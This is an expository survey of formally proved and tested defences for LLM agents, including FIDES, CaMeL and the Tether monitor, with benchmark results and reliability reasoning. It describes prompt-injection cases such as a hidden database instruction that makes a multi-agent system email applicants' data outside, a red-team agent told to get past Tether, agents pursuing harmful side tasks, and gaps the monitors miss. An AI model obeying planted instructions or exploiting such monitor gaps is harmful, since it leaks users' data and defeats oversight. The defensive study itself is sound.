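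FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and a text made from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines them.

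When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, for example when it needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker who controls the email can then influence only one bit of what the planning model sees.

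Before each tool call, FIDES can check that untrusted data did not influence the call and that everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues give a pen-and-paper argument that the tracking behind these checks enforces explicit secrecy. This means that if the steps the agent carries out are applied to two data stores that differ only in their secrets, the resulting public data is the same in both.

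Explicit secrecy does not stop an observer from learning things from the agent's choice of steps. For example, if an agent reads a medical report and then books a cardiologist, someone who sees the booking learns something about the report. The property also leaves out timing, and the formal model treats the language model as deterministic.

Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property, explicit secrecy, because they argue that noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read a secret. Garby and colleagues reply that explicit secrecy is weakest where data can become instructions, as it can in a language-model agent. Both points seem right, and the choice depends on whether an attacker can watch the agent's actions closely.

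### What the AgentDojo tests add

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In a security test, the agent works on one of these tasks and reads data that contains an attacker's hidden instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

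| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, but none succeeded against either agent when the checks were on. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues concluded AgentDojo had scored wrongly, such as attacks it counted as successful even though the policy had blocked them.

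The policy checks alone were therefore enough to stop these attacks. By hiding untrusted data in variables, FIDES let the agent complete more tasks without breaking the policy. On average, it completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. With GPT-4o, it did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks, partly because the policy already let the ordinary agent use many travel tools after reading untrusted data, and because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

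The absence of successful attacks mostly follows from the design. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were certain to be right for these attacks. A real company has to decide which fields to trust without knowing where attacks will come from, and the test doesn't measure how often those decisions would be wrong.

Tallam and Miller cite a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times with each of two language models. It completed 66 of 96 runs without policy checks and 36 with them. In the attack runs that finished, five of 622 attacks succeeded without the checks and none of 588 succeeded with them.

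In these results, the policy checks prevented very few attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The results may understate the checks' value, because AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to exploit CaMeL. For 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a step that an ordinary plan for the task would never contain, so the plan alone should defeat it. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on changing values within the plan, such as Priya's address, and only the policy checks help against that.

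Garby and colleagues also tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda that can mark selected untrusted values as trusted before using them. With three language models, it completed between 31 and 36 of 48 banking runs, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the option to mark values as trusted, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer tasks.

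### Confirmations, cost and false summaries

A deployed version of CaMeL could ask the user to confirm an action instead of refusing it. If each of the 30 banking runs that failed because of the policy checks had led to a confirmation request, users would have seen at least one in nearly a third of all runs. This is only a rough guess, because neither Garby and colleagues nor Costa and colleagues count confirmations. Users who see many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them, in which case the policy gives little protection.

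The evidence on CaMeL's overhead is also thin. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, say that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. They estimate that an agent processing ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds. They base this estimate on published response times for GPT-4, not on measurements of CaMeL.

The guarantee does not cover some harms. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of the week's project emails, and one email contains hidden instructions to leave out a missed deadline. The quarantined model may follow them, and the agent would then send the manager a false summary while following the planned steps exactly and without leaking any secrets. A policy could block the sending of any text derived from untrusted email, but then the agent could not summarise outside email at all.

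### Agents that take requests from other agents

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which becomes a problem when the user is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and one that sends messages. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary about job applicants, and hid an instruction in the database.

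The coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted, but its program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. This made the hidden instruction part of a trusted request. Although each agent followed its own plan correctly, the messaging agent emailed the applicants' information to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing untrusted values through a separate channel, so that the values never appear in the text of a request. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the new channel. They tested CaMeL without security policies. The 0.2% rate understates the risk of using separate CaMeL agents, because the analysis shows that almost any such system that reads untrusted data has the weakness, and an attacker who knows about it can target it every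 time.

### Defences that rest only on tests

Other defences train a language model to ignore hidden instructions, mark untrusted text or try to filter out attacks. None has a stated guarantee that covers every attack, so the only evidence for them comes from tests. One such defence, Tool Filter, asks the model at the start to discard any tools it won't need. In the AgentDojo tests by Costa and colleagues, it let through 20 attacks, about as many as FIDES without policy checks.

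A defence that scores well against a fixed set of attacks may fail once attackers adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study discussed in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), found that adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences it examined. CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on how hidden instructions are worded, so rewording an attack does not help as long as the guarantee's other assumptions hold. Adaptive testing is still useful for checking those assumptions, including those about the labels and the interpreter.

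Results also depend on what testers count as a failure. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, ran 14,294 trials in which an agent might try to delete files. The average failure rate was 1.21% under a rule fixed in advance, which counted only deletions aimed at a protected directory. Also counting deletions of a directory containing the protected one raised the rate to 12.9%, and counting any deletion raised it to 20.2%.

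### Enforcement on live model output

Leong also tested a control outside the language model. It accepts a record into the agent's memory only if the record has a valid signature, and it allows deletions only in the directory named in a separate permission. In 1,350 trials, the agent deleted no files outside the permitted directory.

This total overstates how much testing the deletion check received. In 750 of the trials, the control rejected a forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record before any language model ran. The remaining trials included 83 attempts to delete files outside the permitted directory. Of these, 34 used symbolic links, which are names in one directory that point to files elsewhere, and would have passed a simple check of the file's path. Leong describes the trials as testing whether the checks work correctly, not how well they resist an adaptive attacker. A separate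 set of 473 attacks exposed one implementation flaw, which has since been fixed.

The control did not prevent misuse of a valid permission. In 31 of 42 trials, a participant with such a permission got the agent to delete files inside the permitted directory. Leong released no code or data with this version of the study, so other researchers cannot yet check the results directly. This version also corrects several claims in an earlier one.

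### Rules about history need a trustworthy record

Some policies depend on what happened earlier, such as a rule that nobody may delete a file without prior approval. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on recorded agent runs, including AgentDojo's, but did not run any agents themselves.

The rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. Kekatos and colleagues note that a simple list of forbidden actions would have given the same results.

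The limitation was in the data, since the benchmarks rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. The monitoring software was probably not at fault, because on another benchmark, STAC, three monitors, including one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks.

Rules that checked where a value (such as the payee of a transfer) came from separated attacks from harmless runs better. But an attacker could defeat a simple version by planting one line in the data the agent read, which hid 94–99% of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by linking each value to the lookup that produced it, without losing detections or adding false alarms. They propose a twelve-field log format so that future benchmarks can test such rules properly.

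## Tether: a proved policy on top of a tested monitor

A better log format helps only if its entries describe what the agent did. A payment tool's arguments show who gets the money and how much. But coding agents usually work in a terminal, where a tool call is a shell command. A command that runs a script may read, change or send many files, and its text often doesn't show which ones. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a log entry for a shell command doesn't even prove that the corresponding process ran. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) argues that checks on tool calls miss some of what happens in the operating system, and enforces policies there instead.

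*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) also monitors the operating system, and adds proofs. The team, from Google DeepMind, Google and two US universities, published the design in November. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its outgoing network requests at a proxy. It works out what the command did from its system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. It then checks these actions against a policy, and makes the file changes permanent only if the policy allows every action. The team proved properties of the policy in Lean and tested the part that interprets system calls.

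### The same upload, allowed and then denied

Suppose a company keeps an inventory of its servers in the file servers.csv. An agent may read the file for local checks but must not send it to an outside site. The agent may send a harmless status report, report.txt, to GitHub. It issues three commands, simplified here:

```
upload report.txt to api.github.com
copy servers.csv to report.txt
upload report.txt to api.github.com
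```

The first and third commands are identical, so a control that judges each command separately has to allow both or deny both. Tether labels every file. Here servers.csv starts as Sensitive and report.txt as Public, and the policy allows an upload only if the file is Public.

1. report.txt is Public, so Tether allows the upload.
2. No rule restricts this copy, so Tether allows it and changes the label of report.txt to Sensitive.
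3. report.txt is now Sensitive, so Tether denies the upload.

If the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files, each copy keeps the label, and the same rule denies the upload.

Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that adds conditions about earlier calls. Dogwood keeps a log of events but no label for each file, so its rules have to describe the chain of copies that led to an upload. If there are m kinds of copying action, covering every chain of up to k copies takes

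m + m² + … + m^k

patterns. With five kinds of action and up to four copies, that is 780 patterns, and they would still not cover a chain of five. A broader rule could forbid the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory. However, it would also block a report that the agent had copied from a public template.

### Labels, state and update rules

The labels in the team's policy have two parts. Confidentiality has four levels, Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and integrity has two, Trusted < Untrusted. To combine two labels, Tether takes the more restrictive level in each part, an operation written ⊔:

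(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted).

Tether's security state consists of three things:

- The context taint T is the combined label of the data the agent has seen.
- The privilege P records whether the agent is acting as an ordinary user or an administrator.
- The sensitivity map σ gives a label to each file and network address, with separate labels for attributes such as a file's size.

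There are 11 abstract actions, each with a rule for updating the state. Four of the rules are as follows, leaving out an extra term for the label of the destination folder:

- read(r): T becomes T ⊔ σ(r), because the agent has now seen the contents of r.
- copy(s, d): σ(d) becomes σ(s). T stays the same, because the data moved between files without passing through the agent.
- write(d): σ(d) becomes σ(d) ⊔ T, because the agent may be writing down something it read earlier.
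- upload(s, h): the state stays the same. The policy checks the labels before the data leaves for the address h.

The agent can do more after copying servers.csv than after reading it. If it copies the file, it can still upload public files. If it reads the file by printing it to the terminal, T becomes Sensitive. A fuller version of the upload rule checks T ⊔ σ(s), so the agent then can't upload even a public file, except to an approved address. None of the 11 actions lowers T. The team says it could add an action for deliberately lowering a label, but its policy did not need one.

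### Four theorems about the policy language

Tether's policies contain rules that allow or deny particular actions, and a default for actions that no rule matches. A policy can also require another policy, which means that an action must satisfy both. Sistla and colleagues proved four properties in Lean, for any set of labels with a suitable ordering:

- If a rule denies an action, adding more rules to the policy cannot turn the denial into a permission.
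- If a required policy denies an action, the whole policy denies it, whatever its other rules and its default allow.
- The order of the rules and of the included policies does not affect the decision.
- A denied action leaves the security state unchanged.

The second theorem would help a company whose security team writes one policy that every project must include. A project team might add a careless rule, but the rule could not permit anything the required policy forbids.

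Like Cedar's theorems about forbid policies, these theorems follow fairly directly from the definitions and hold even for a policy that allows every upload. The fourth is about labels rather than files, so it matches reality only if Tether discards a denied command's changes and keeps the command's output from the agent.

Tether's monitor runs the same Lean code that the theorems cover, so it avoids Cedar's gap between model and program. Tether still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, and fuzzing of lean-zip found a memory fault in the runtime. For speed, the team suggests a compiled version in a language such as Rust, with differential testing against the Lean version, as in Cedar.

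### A proof about one policy

To check a particular policy, the user describes a bad state, and the theorem to prove is that no sequence of actions allowed by the policy leads to it:

for every sequence a₁, …, aₘ, the state after a₁, …, aₘ is not bad.

One invariant that the team proved is called "no secret access". If the confidentiality part of T is at most Sensitive at the start, then it is at most Sensitive at the end, and no data that was Secret at the start has reached the agent. The first half has a short proof by induction, much like the proof for the payment gate:

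1. Before the first action, T is at most Sensitive by assumption.
2. Suppose that this holds after n actions. If Tether denies the next one, the state doesn't change.
3. If Tether allows the agent to read a file or receive data from the network, the policy has checked that the source is at most Sensitive. Combining two labels that are at most Sensitive gives a label that is at most Sensitive.
4. No other action changes T.

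The second half rules out mistakes such as an update rule for copying that wrongly labels every copy Public. Under that rule, the agent could read a copy of a secret file without raising T, and the first half would still hold. The second half would fail, because it defines where data has gone without using the labels. The proof therefore also has to show that the labels track the data as it moves.

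The policy in the experiments has 24 rules, and the team proved seven invariants about it that hold for sequences of any length. One is that the agent cannot gain administrator privileges after seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data. Another is that Secret data never leaves the local network. A language model writes each proof or proposes a counterexample, and Lean checks the result.

All seven invariants take the starting labels as given. If someone labels a confidential file Internal by mistake, the policy can let the agent upload it to an outside address, and every invariant still holds.

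### From system calls to abstract actions

The theorems are about sequences of abstract actions such as read and copy. A component called Isolate produces these sequences from the system calls and network requests it observes. The proofs assume that Isolate does this correctly, an assumption Sistla and colleagues call the semantic contract. Isolate is therefore in the trusted base, together with the operating system kernel, the tracing tool, the disposable file layer and the network proxy.

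Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state this kind of assumption in a general form. Let Eff(S, a) be the set of effects that action a actually has when the system is in state S, and let Req(a) be the set of effects that the monitor has verified as requested. Suppose the monitor allows an action only if Req(a) lies within a limit B set by the user. Then

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ B,

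so no action can exceed the limit. The monitor enforces the second inclusion, but the first is an assumption about what the monitor can see. The argument also needs complete mediation, meaning that every effect the user wants to control passes through the monitor.

In the three-command example, the first inclusion would fail if Isolate missed the copy in the second command. Then report.txt would stay Public, Tether would allow the third command, and the inventory would reach GitHub, even though every theorem in Lean would still be true.

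Kekatos and colleagues measured the effect of a faulty translation. They sorted tool calls into types by matching words in the tools' names, and two errors in the matching initially put some calls in the wrong type. With the errors corrected, their rules flagged 8.5 percentage points more of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 2.4 points fewer of the harmless runs. A proof about the monitoring software could not have revealed these errors, because they occurred before the software received its input.

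Isolate tries to avoid missing anything by assuming the worst. It records which files each process has read and passes this list on to any process that receives data from it. When a process writes to a file, Isolate chooses the action as follows:

- If the process has read no files, Isolate reports a write.
- If it has read one file, Isolate reports a copy from that file.
- If it has read several, Isolate reports that the process combined them, and the destination gets their combined label.

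Suppose a script reads a.txt and then writes an unrelated sentence to b.txt. Isolate reports a copy because system calls don't show whether the sentence came from a.txt. Similarly, when a process sends data over the network, Isolate treats every file the process has read as uploaded. These assumptions satisfy the first inclusion by making Req(a) larger than necessary, so Tether sometimes refuses harmless commands.

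### Fuzzing the translation

To test Isolate, Sistla and colleagues built a fuzzer that generates small workflows and runs each one along two paths. A workflow might copy servers.csv to a temporary file, copy that file to report.txt and then upload the report. The test proceeds as follows:

1. The fuzzer writes the workflow directly as abstract actions, which gives the correct sequence by construction. The Lean monitor processes this sequence and returns a reference decision and a final state.
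2. For each step of the workflow, the fuzzer randomly chooses a real way to carry it out on Linux, such as a standard copying program or a chain of several programs. Together these choices form a shell script.
3. Isolate runs the script and infers a sequence of abstract actions. The same monitor processes this sequence with the same policy and starting labels.
4. The fuzzer compares the two decisions and the two final states.

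The reference decision in this example is to deny the upload, so if the script's upload goes through, Isolate has lost track of the data somewhere. Comparing states can reveal faults that comparing decisions would miss. If the workflow stopped before the upload, both paths would end in "allow" even if Isolate had left the wrong label on report.txt. A label that is too low is a security fault, while one that is too high only risks an unnecessary refusal.

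This is differential testing, as in Cedar, but it compares an inferred sequence of actions with the intended one instead of comparing two implementations. Both paths use the same monitor and policy, so errors in either may not show up in the comparison, and the Lean proofs have to cover them.

The fuzzer can carry out a step only in the ways its developers gave it, so it can't test a way of moving data that they didn't think of. Sistla and colleagues report that fuzzing and red teaming exposed gaps in Isolate's tracing, which they fixed, but they don't say in the main text or the appendices how many workflows they ran or how many faults the fuzzer found. Without these counts, the 3/n rule can't give even a rough bound on how often Isolate mistranslates a workflow.

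The attacker in the red-team exercise was an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash, with instructions to get past Tether. Five of its ten tasks were to send out a protected file, and the other five were to change one. Each task ran for up to 15 rounds, and the attacker could adapt after each denial. A second language model discarded any action of a kind that Tether does not model. Over three versions of Tether, the attacks' success rate fell from 40% to zero.

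The fall from 40% to zero shows that the early versions had serious gaps, even though the policy on top was proved. The final zero is weaker evidence that those gaps were closed. The 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 2% if the 150 possible rounds were independent trials, but rounds of the same task have much in common, and counting only the ten tasks gives a bound of 26%. The team had also fixed Tether in response to earlier rounds of the exercise, and a different attacker might look for other gaps.

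### Replaying recorded attacks

The main evaluation used recorded runs of coding agents, called trajectories, from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks and four harmful side tasks. LinuxArena has over 340 software-engineering tasks and 81 side tasks. The agent does only its main task in a benign trajectory and also pursues a side task in an adversarial one.

Sistla and colleagues rebuilt each task's environment and replayed the agent's commands through Tether. They left out trajectories they could not replay in full, then kept only those in scope, where Isolate could trace every action and the policy language could describe it. They ran the same trajectories through Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. They tested Auto Mode with its default rules alone and with Tether's policy added.

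| Benchmark | Monitor | Adversarial trajectories blocked | Benign trajectories blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
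| | Auto Mode with policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether did much better than Auto Mode on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena the result is mixed, because Auto Mode with the policy missed two attacks but wrongly blocked only a third as many benign trajectories as Tether. The choice of attacks favours Tether, because it leaves out those that Tether cannot model but a language model might recognise. Auto Mode's verdicts can also change when it reviews the same trajectory again.

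Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, and seven were requests to outside addresses that the task had not mentioned. The team considers these 57 refusals correct, which would leave 17 real mistakes, or 1.1% of benign trajectories. In those 17 cases, the agent ran a command, such as a text search across the whole disk, that also opened secret files. Isolate cannot detect whether anyone used the contents. *ExecWeave* describes a related limit of monitoring only the operating system, where the record shows an effect but not which agent or tool call caused it.

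When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-positive rate is low. If one session in 10,000 contains an attack and Tether wrongly blocks 4.7% of the others, it will block about 470 harmless sessions for each attack it stops.

Tether missed none of the in-scope attacks, so the 3/n rule gives these 95% upper bounds on its miss rate:

- MonitoringBenchHonest: 3/199, or 1.5%
- LinuxArena: 3/145, or 2.1%
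- both together: 3/344, or 0.9%

These bounds are only rough, because the trials are not independent. The 199 adversarial trajectories in MonitoringBenchHonest share four side tasks. If Tether always blocked either all or none of the attempts at a given side task, there would effectively be only four trials, and the exact formula would give an upper bound of 53%. The right upper bound is probably between 1.5% and 53%, depending on how much the attempts at each side task differ.

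The policy was also developed using the test data. The team had a language model propose rules, ran them on benchmark trajectories, revised them and repeated the process, checking the invariants in Lean each time. The team used no information about the side tasks when it set the labels and permitted addresses for each task, which reduces the problem. Still, measuring how well the policy works on unfamiliar attacks would require attacks that played no part in its development. The recorded agents also acted without Tether, so they could not adapt to its refusals.

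### Behaviour outside the model

Many attacks in the benchmarks were out of scope. Some were semantic, meaning that the harm lies in the content of an action that the policy rightly permits. For example, an agent allowed to edit a program could make a harmful change to it. System calls show that the agent changed the file, but not whether the change was harmful. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest trajectories and 22.1% of LinuxArena trajectories require a judgment about content. They suggest adding a language model to classify such actions, but any guarantee would then depend on the classifications being correct.

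Other trajectories involve databases or programs that keep running in the background. Isolate does not follow individual records through a database, and it stops tracing when the main command finishes. Tether can still detect when a command uses these channels, and either block it or ask the user. A stricter policy that did this would intercept another 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest trajectories and 71.5% of LinuxArena trajectories. The team gives no false-positive rate for the stricter policy. It could be high, because an agent doing software engineering would routinely use databases and background services.

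Tether also cannot guarantee noninterference, the property that Garby and colleagues proved for LLMbda, because that property compares two runs and Tether observes only one at a time.

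## How proofs and tests are weighed together in a decision to deploy

A company considering deploying an agent behind Tether would have seven proved invariants, a small red-team exercise and several hundred replayed attacks, but no obvious way to weigh them together. Aviation and security certifiers already combine proofs with tests, and they have rules for which can replace the other.

### Rules for aircraft and security products

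Developers of aircraft software usually seek approval under a standard called DO-178C. It requires tests that compare the program with its requirements, on both normal and abnormal inputs. A supplement, DO-333, sets out how formal analysis can count towards approval. Before the supplement was adopted, Joyce (2011) explained in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that it applies only when developers replace some of the testing with formal analysis, and that the result should be at least as good as the conventional approach.

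The usual candidates for replacement are unit tests, each of which runs one small piece of code. Developers who rely on unit tests also measure which parts of the code the tests executed. Code that no test reached may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for. A proof doesn't execute anything, so DO-333 substitutes four other objectives. The developer has to show that:

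- the analysis covers every case of each requirement
- the set of requirements is complete
- data flows through the program only as intended
- no code lacks a requirement behind it

Military Embedded Systems reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation have shown how to meet these objectives by combining formal verification with human review. The second objective matters most for a control like the payment gate, which was proved to meet its specification even though the specification left out the approved amount.

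A proof cannot replace every test. Developers still have to run the finished program on the target computer, because the compiler and hardware are part of the proof's trusted base. For programs in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proofs, Military Embedded Systems describes a way to make these tests check the compiler as well:

1. Programmers write a contract beside each function, and a tool proves that every function meets its contract.
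2. They compile the program with the contracts turned into run-time checks, and run the integration tests, which exercise the parts together. If the compiler had mistranslated a function so that it broke its contract, a check would very probably fail.
3. They run the same tests without the checks and compare the outputs. If the outputs are identical, compiling the checks has very probably not changed how the compiler translates the rest of the program.

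In 2012 NASA expected that developers and certification authorities would need further guidance on DO-333, so it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write worked examples, published as NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. At the highest, EAL7, a developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the product's interfaces and a formal high-level design. An independent evaluator must also try to break into the product, acting as an attacker with high "attack potential", a score based on time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. EAL6 requires equally strong penetration testing but accepts less formal descriptions of the interfaces and design.

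DO-333 lets a proof replace some tests, but the Common Criteria require penetration testing even when a product has a proof. The rules differ because the tests have different purposes. A unit test checks code against a requirement, which a proof can do for every input. A penetration tester looks for attack routes that the specification and attacker model may have left out, and the proof does not cover those routes.

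### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

These rules determine what evidence a developer must collect, but not how to turn it into a probability of failure. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) derives such a probability for systems with a backup. The work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might plausibly claim its design has none.

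If both systems were complex, multiplying their failure rates would usually give too low a figure. Suppose 1% of emergencies are hard to recognise, each system misses 10% of those, and neither misses an easy one. Each system then fails in one emergency in 1,000. Multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in a million, but the true rate is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-4,

or one in 10,000. The failures cluster on the same hard cases, even though the systems fail independently within each case.

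Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple system. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand, which here means an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. Let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The derivation has three steps:

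1. If A works, the reactor shuts down. If B is perfect, the reactor also shuts down. The two can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. Then P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. Whether B has a fault somewhere is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. Once pA and pB are known, learning that A failed on one demand does not change the probability that B is imperfect. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

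P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB.

With pA = 10^-3 and pB = 10^-2, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

"Perfect" here is a stronger claim than "proved". Littlewood and Rushby define a perfect system as one that never violates its critical safety properties, however long it runs, and their definition covers every part of its design and implementation. A valid proof does not establish perfection, because the specification could be wrong, but it is evidence that pB, the probability that the channel is imperfect, is small. A careful review of the specification and a clean record in tests are also evidence of this. A failure in testing would refute the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby hold that the channel must then be replaced entirely. By that standard, Tether's developers could not claim that Isolate was perfect just because they had fixed the gaps a red team found.

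### Doubts that affect both channels

In practice, assessors do not know pA and pB, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the engineers understood the requirements well, in which case pA is 0.0002 and pB is 0.002, or badly, in which case they are 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still 10^-3 and 10^-2, but the expected product is

½ × (0.0002 × 0.002 + 0.0018 × 0.018) = 1.64 × 10^-5,

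which is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such connections come from possible causes of failure that both channels share, such as a common sensor or a misunderstood requirement. They suggest putting all of these into one number, C, and assuming that both channels fail whenever a shared fault exists. The bound becomes approximately

C + PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's overall probabilities. They propose 10^-5 as a cautious value for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failures. In the example, the bound rises to 2 × 10^-5. A hundredfold improvement in PB would then only halve it, to about 1.01 × 10^-5, so at that point effort is better spent on the shared requirements than on more proof.

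### An agent behind the payment gate

The same reasoning applies to an agent behind a proved control. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to aircraft in which a simple monitor watches a complex system. This arrangement is closer to an agent control than two reactor shutdown systems are. In the payment example, channel A is the agent and channel B is the gate. The harm is an unapproved payment above 1,000 pounds, which happens only if the agent requests it and the gate releases it.

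Suppose tests on realistic tasks suggest a rate of one bad request per 1,000 tasks, and assessors put the chance that the gate has any relevant fault at 1%. If bad requests and gate faults have no shared causes, the probability of harm is at most 10^-5 per task. Over 100,000 tasks, the company should expect at most one unapproved payment on average. But there is a 99% chance that the gate has no relevant fault and no such payment happens, and a 1% chance that it has a fault, in which case there could be around 100.

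A proof can also provide evidence that a control will never fail, which testing alone cannot easily do. Strigini and Wright note in *conservative claims for the probability of perfection* that a probability of imperfection helps when an assessor needs to know the chance that a system will never fail in its lifetime. A control that fails once in 100,000 tasks would be expected to fail ten times in a million, while one with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of no failures, however many tasks it handles.

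Both figures have to refer to the same harm. The repaired gate can still pay an approved invoice twice, so for duplicate payments pB is 1 and the bound is no better than the agent's own error rate. The company could not use the 1% figure for this harm, even though the gate and its proof are unchanged.

The two channels should also share as little as possible. If the agent reads the amount from the same altered invoice record that a manager saw when approving it, both the request and the approval will be wrong. A mistake in the written payment policy could also mislead both the people who test the agent and those who specify the gate. These possibilities belong in C.

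An attacker changes the calculation because pA describes randomly selected tasks. If each hostile email independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of making the agent request a bad payment, an attacker who sends 1,000 of them succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 0.63.

The bound on harm from the whole campaign is then 0.63 × 0.01, or about 0.6%. If the attacker finds wording that works every time, pA is 1 and the bound is pB, or 1%.

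The gate's 1% does not depend on which requests the attacker chooses, because perfection covers all of them. The pessimistic assumption in the second step of the derivation is also more realistic against an attacker. On random tasks, an imperfect gate might handle almost every bad request correctly, but a skilled attacker looks for the one it mishandles. But the estimate of pB must allow for everything the attacker can do, including approving a payment with a stolen password.

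pB is usually the least well supported number in the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining the control as one draw from all the programs that the same methods might have produced for the same problem, with pB as the share that contain a critical fault. Nobody can count those programs, so assessors have to estimate pB by judgment. The faults that researchers found in the interfaces, specifications and configurations around verified programs suggest that 1% would be optimistic for a complete agent control. Many of those faults would not have caused a critical failure, so they don't provide a better estimate. If assessors could defend only a value of 50%, the proof would at most halve the bound from testing.

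### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover an AI system's effects on the world as well as the control around it. David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
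- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification as far as the world model is accurate. The result can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

The payment gate is a very small example. Its world model covers approvals and payments, its specification forbids large unapproved payments, and the induction is the proof. The proposal is much more ambitious because a specification might concern injuries, power cuts or the spread of a disease, and the world model would have to predict how an agent's actions could cause them.

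Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols and models of the physical world are only approximations, so no proof can strongly guarantee what an AI system will do there. He adds that models of complicated systems, such as living things, need far more data than anyone can collect. Even with a guarantee about a physical device, people would have to keep inspecting it to confirm that it still matches its description.

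Defenders reply that a world model can still be useful if it allows a range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The proof then has to hold for every outcome in that range. For example, Bak and Tran assumed in their analysis of ACAS Xu that the other aircraft flies straight, but a more cautious model could let it turn at any rate up to some limit. Engineers can also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler fallback if events depart from the model.

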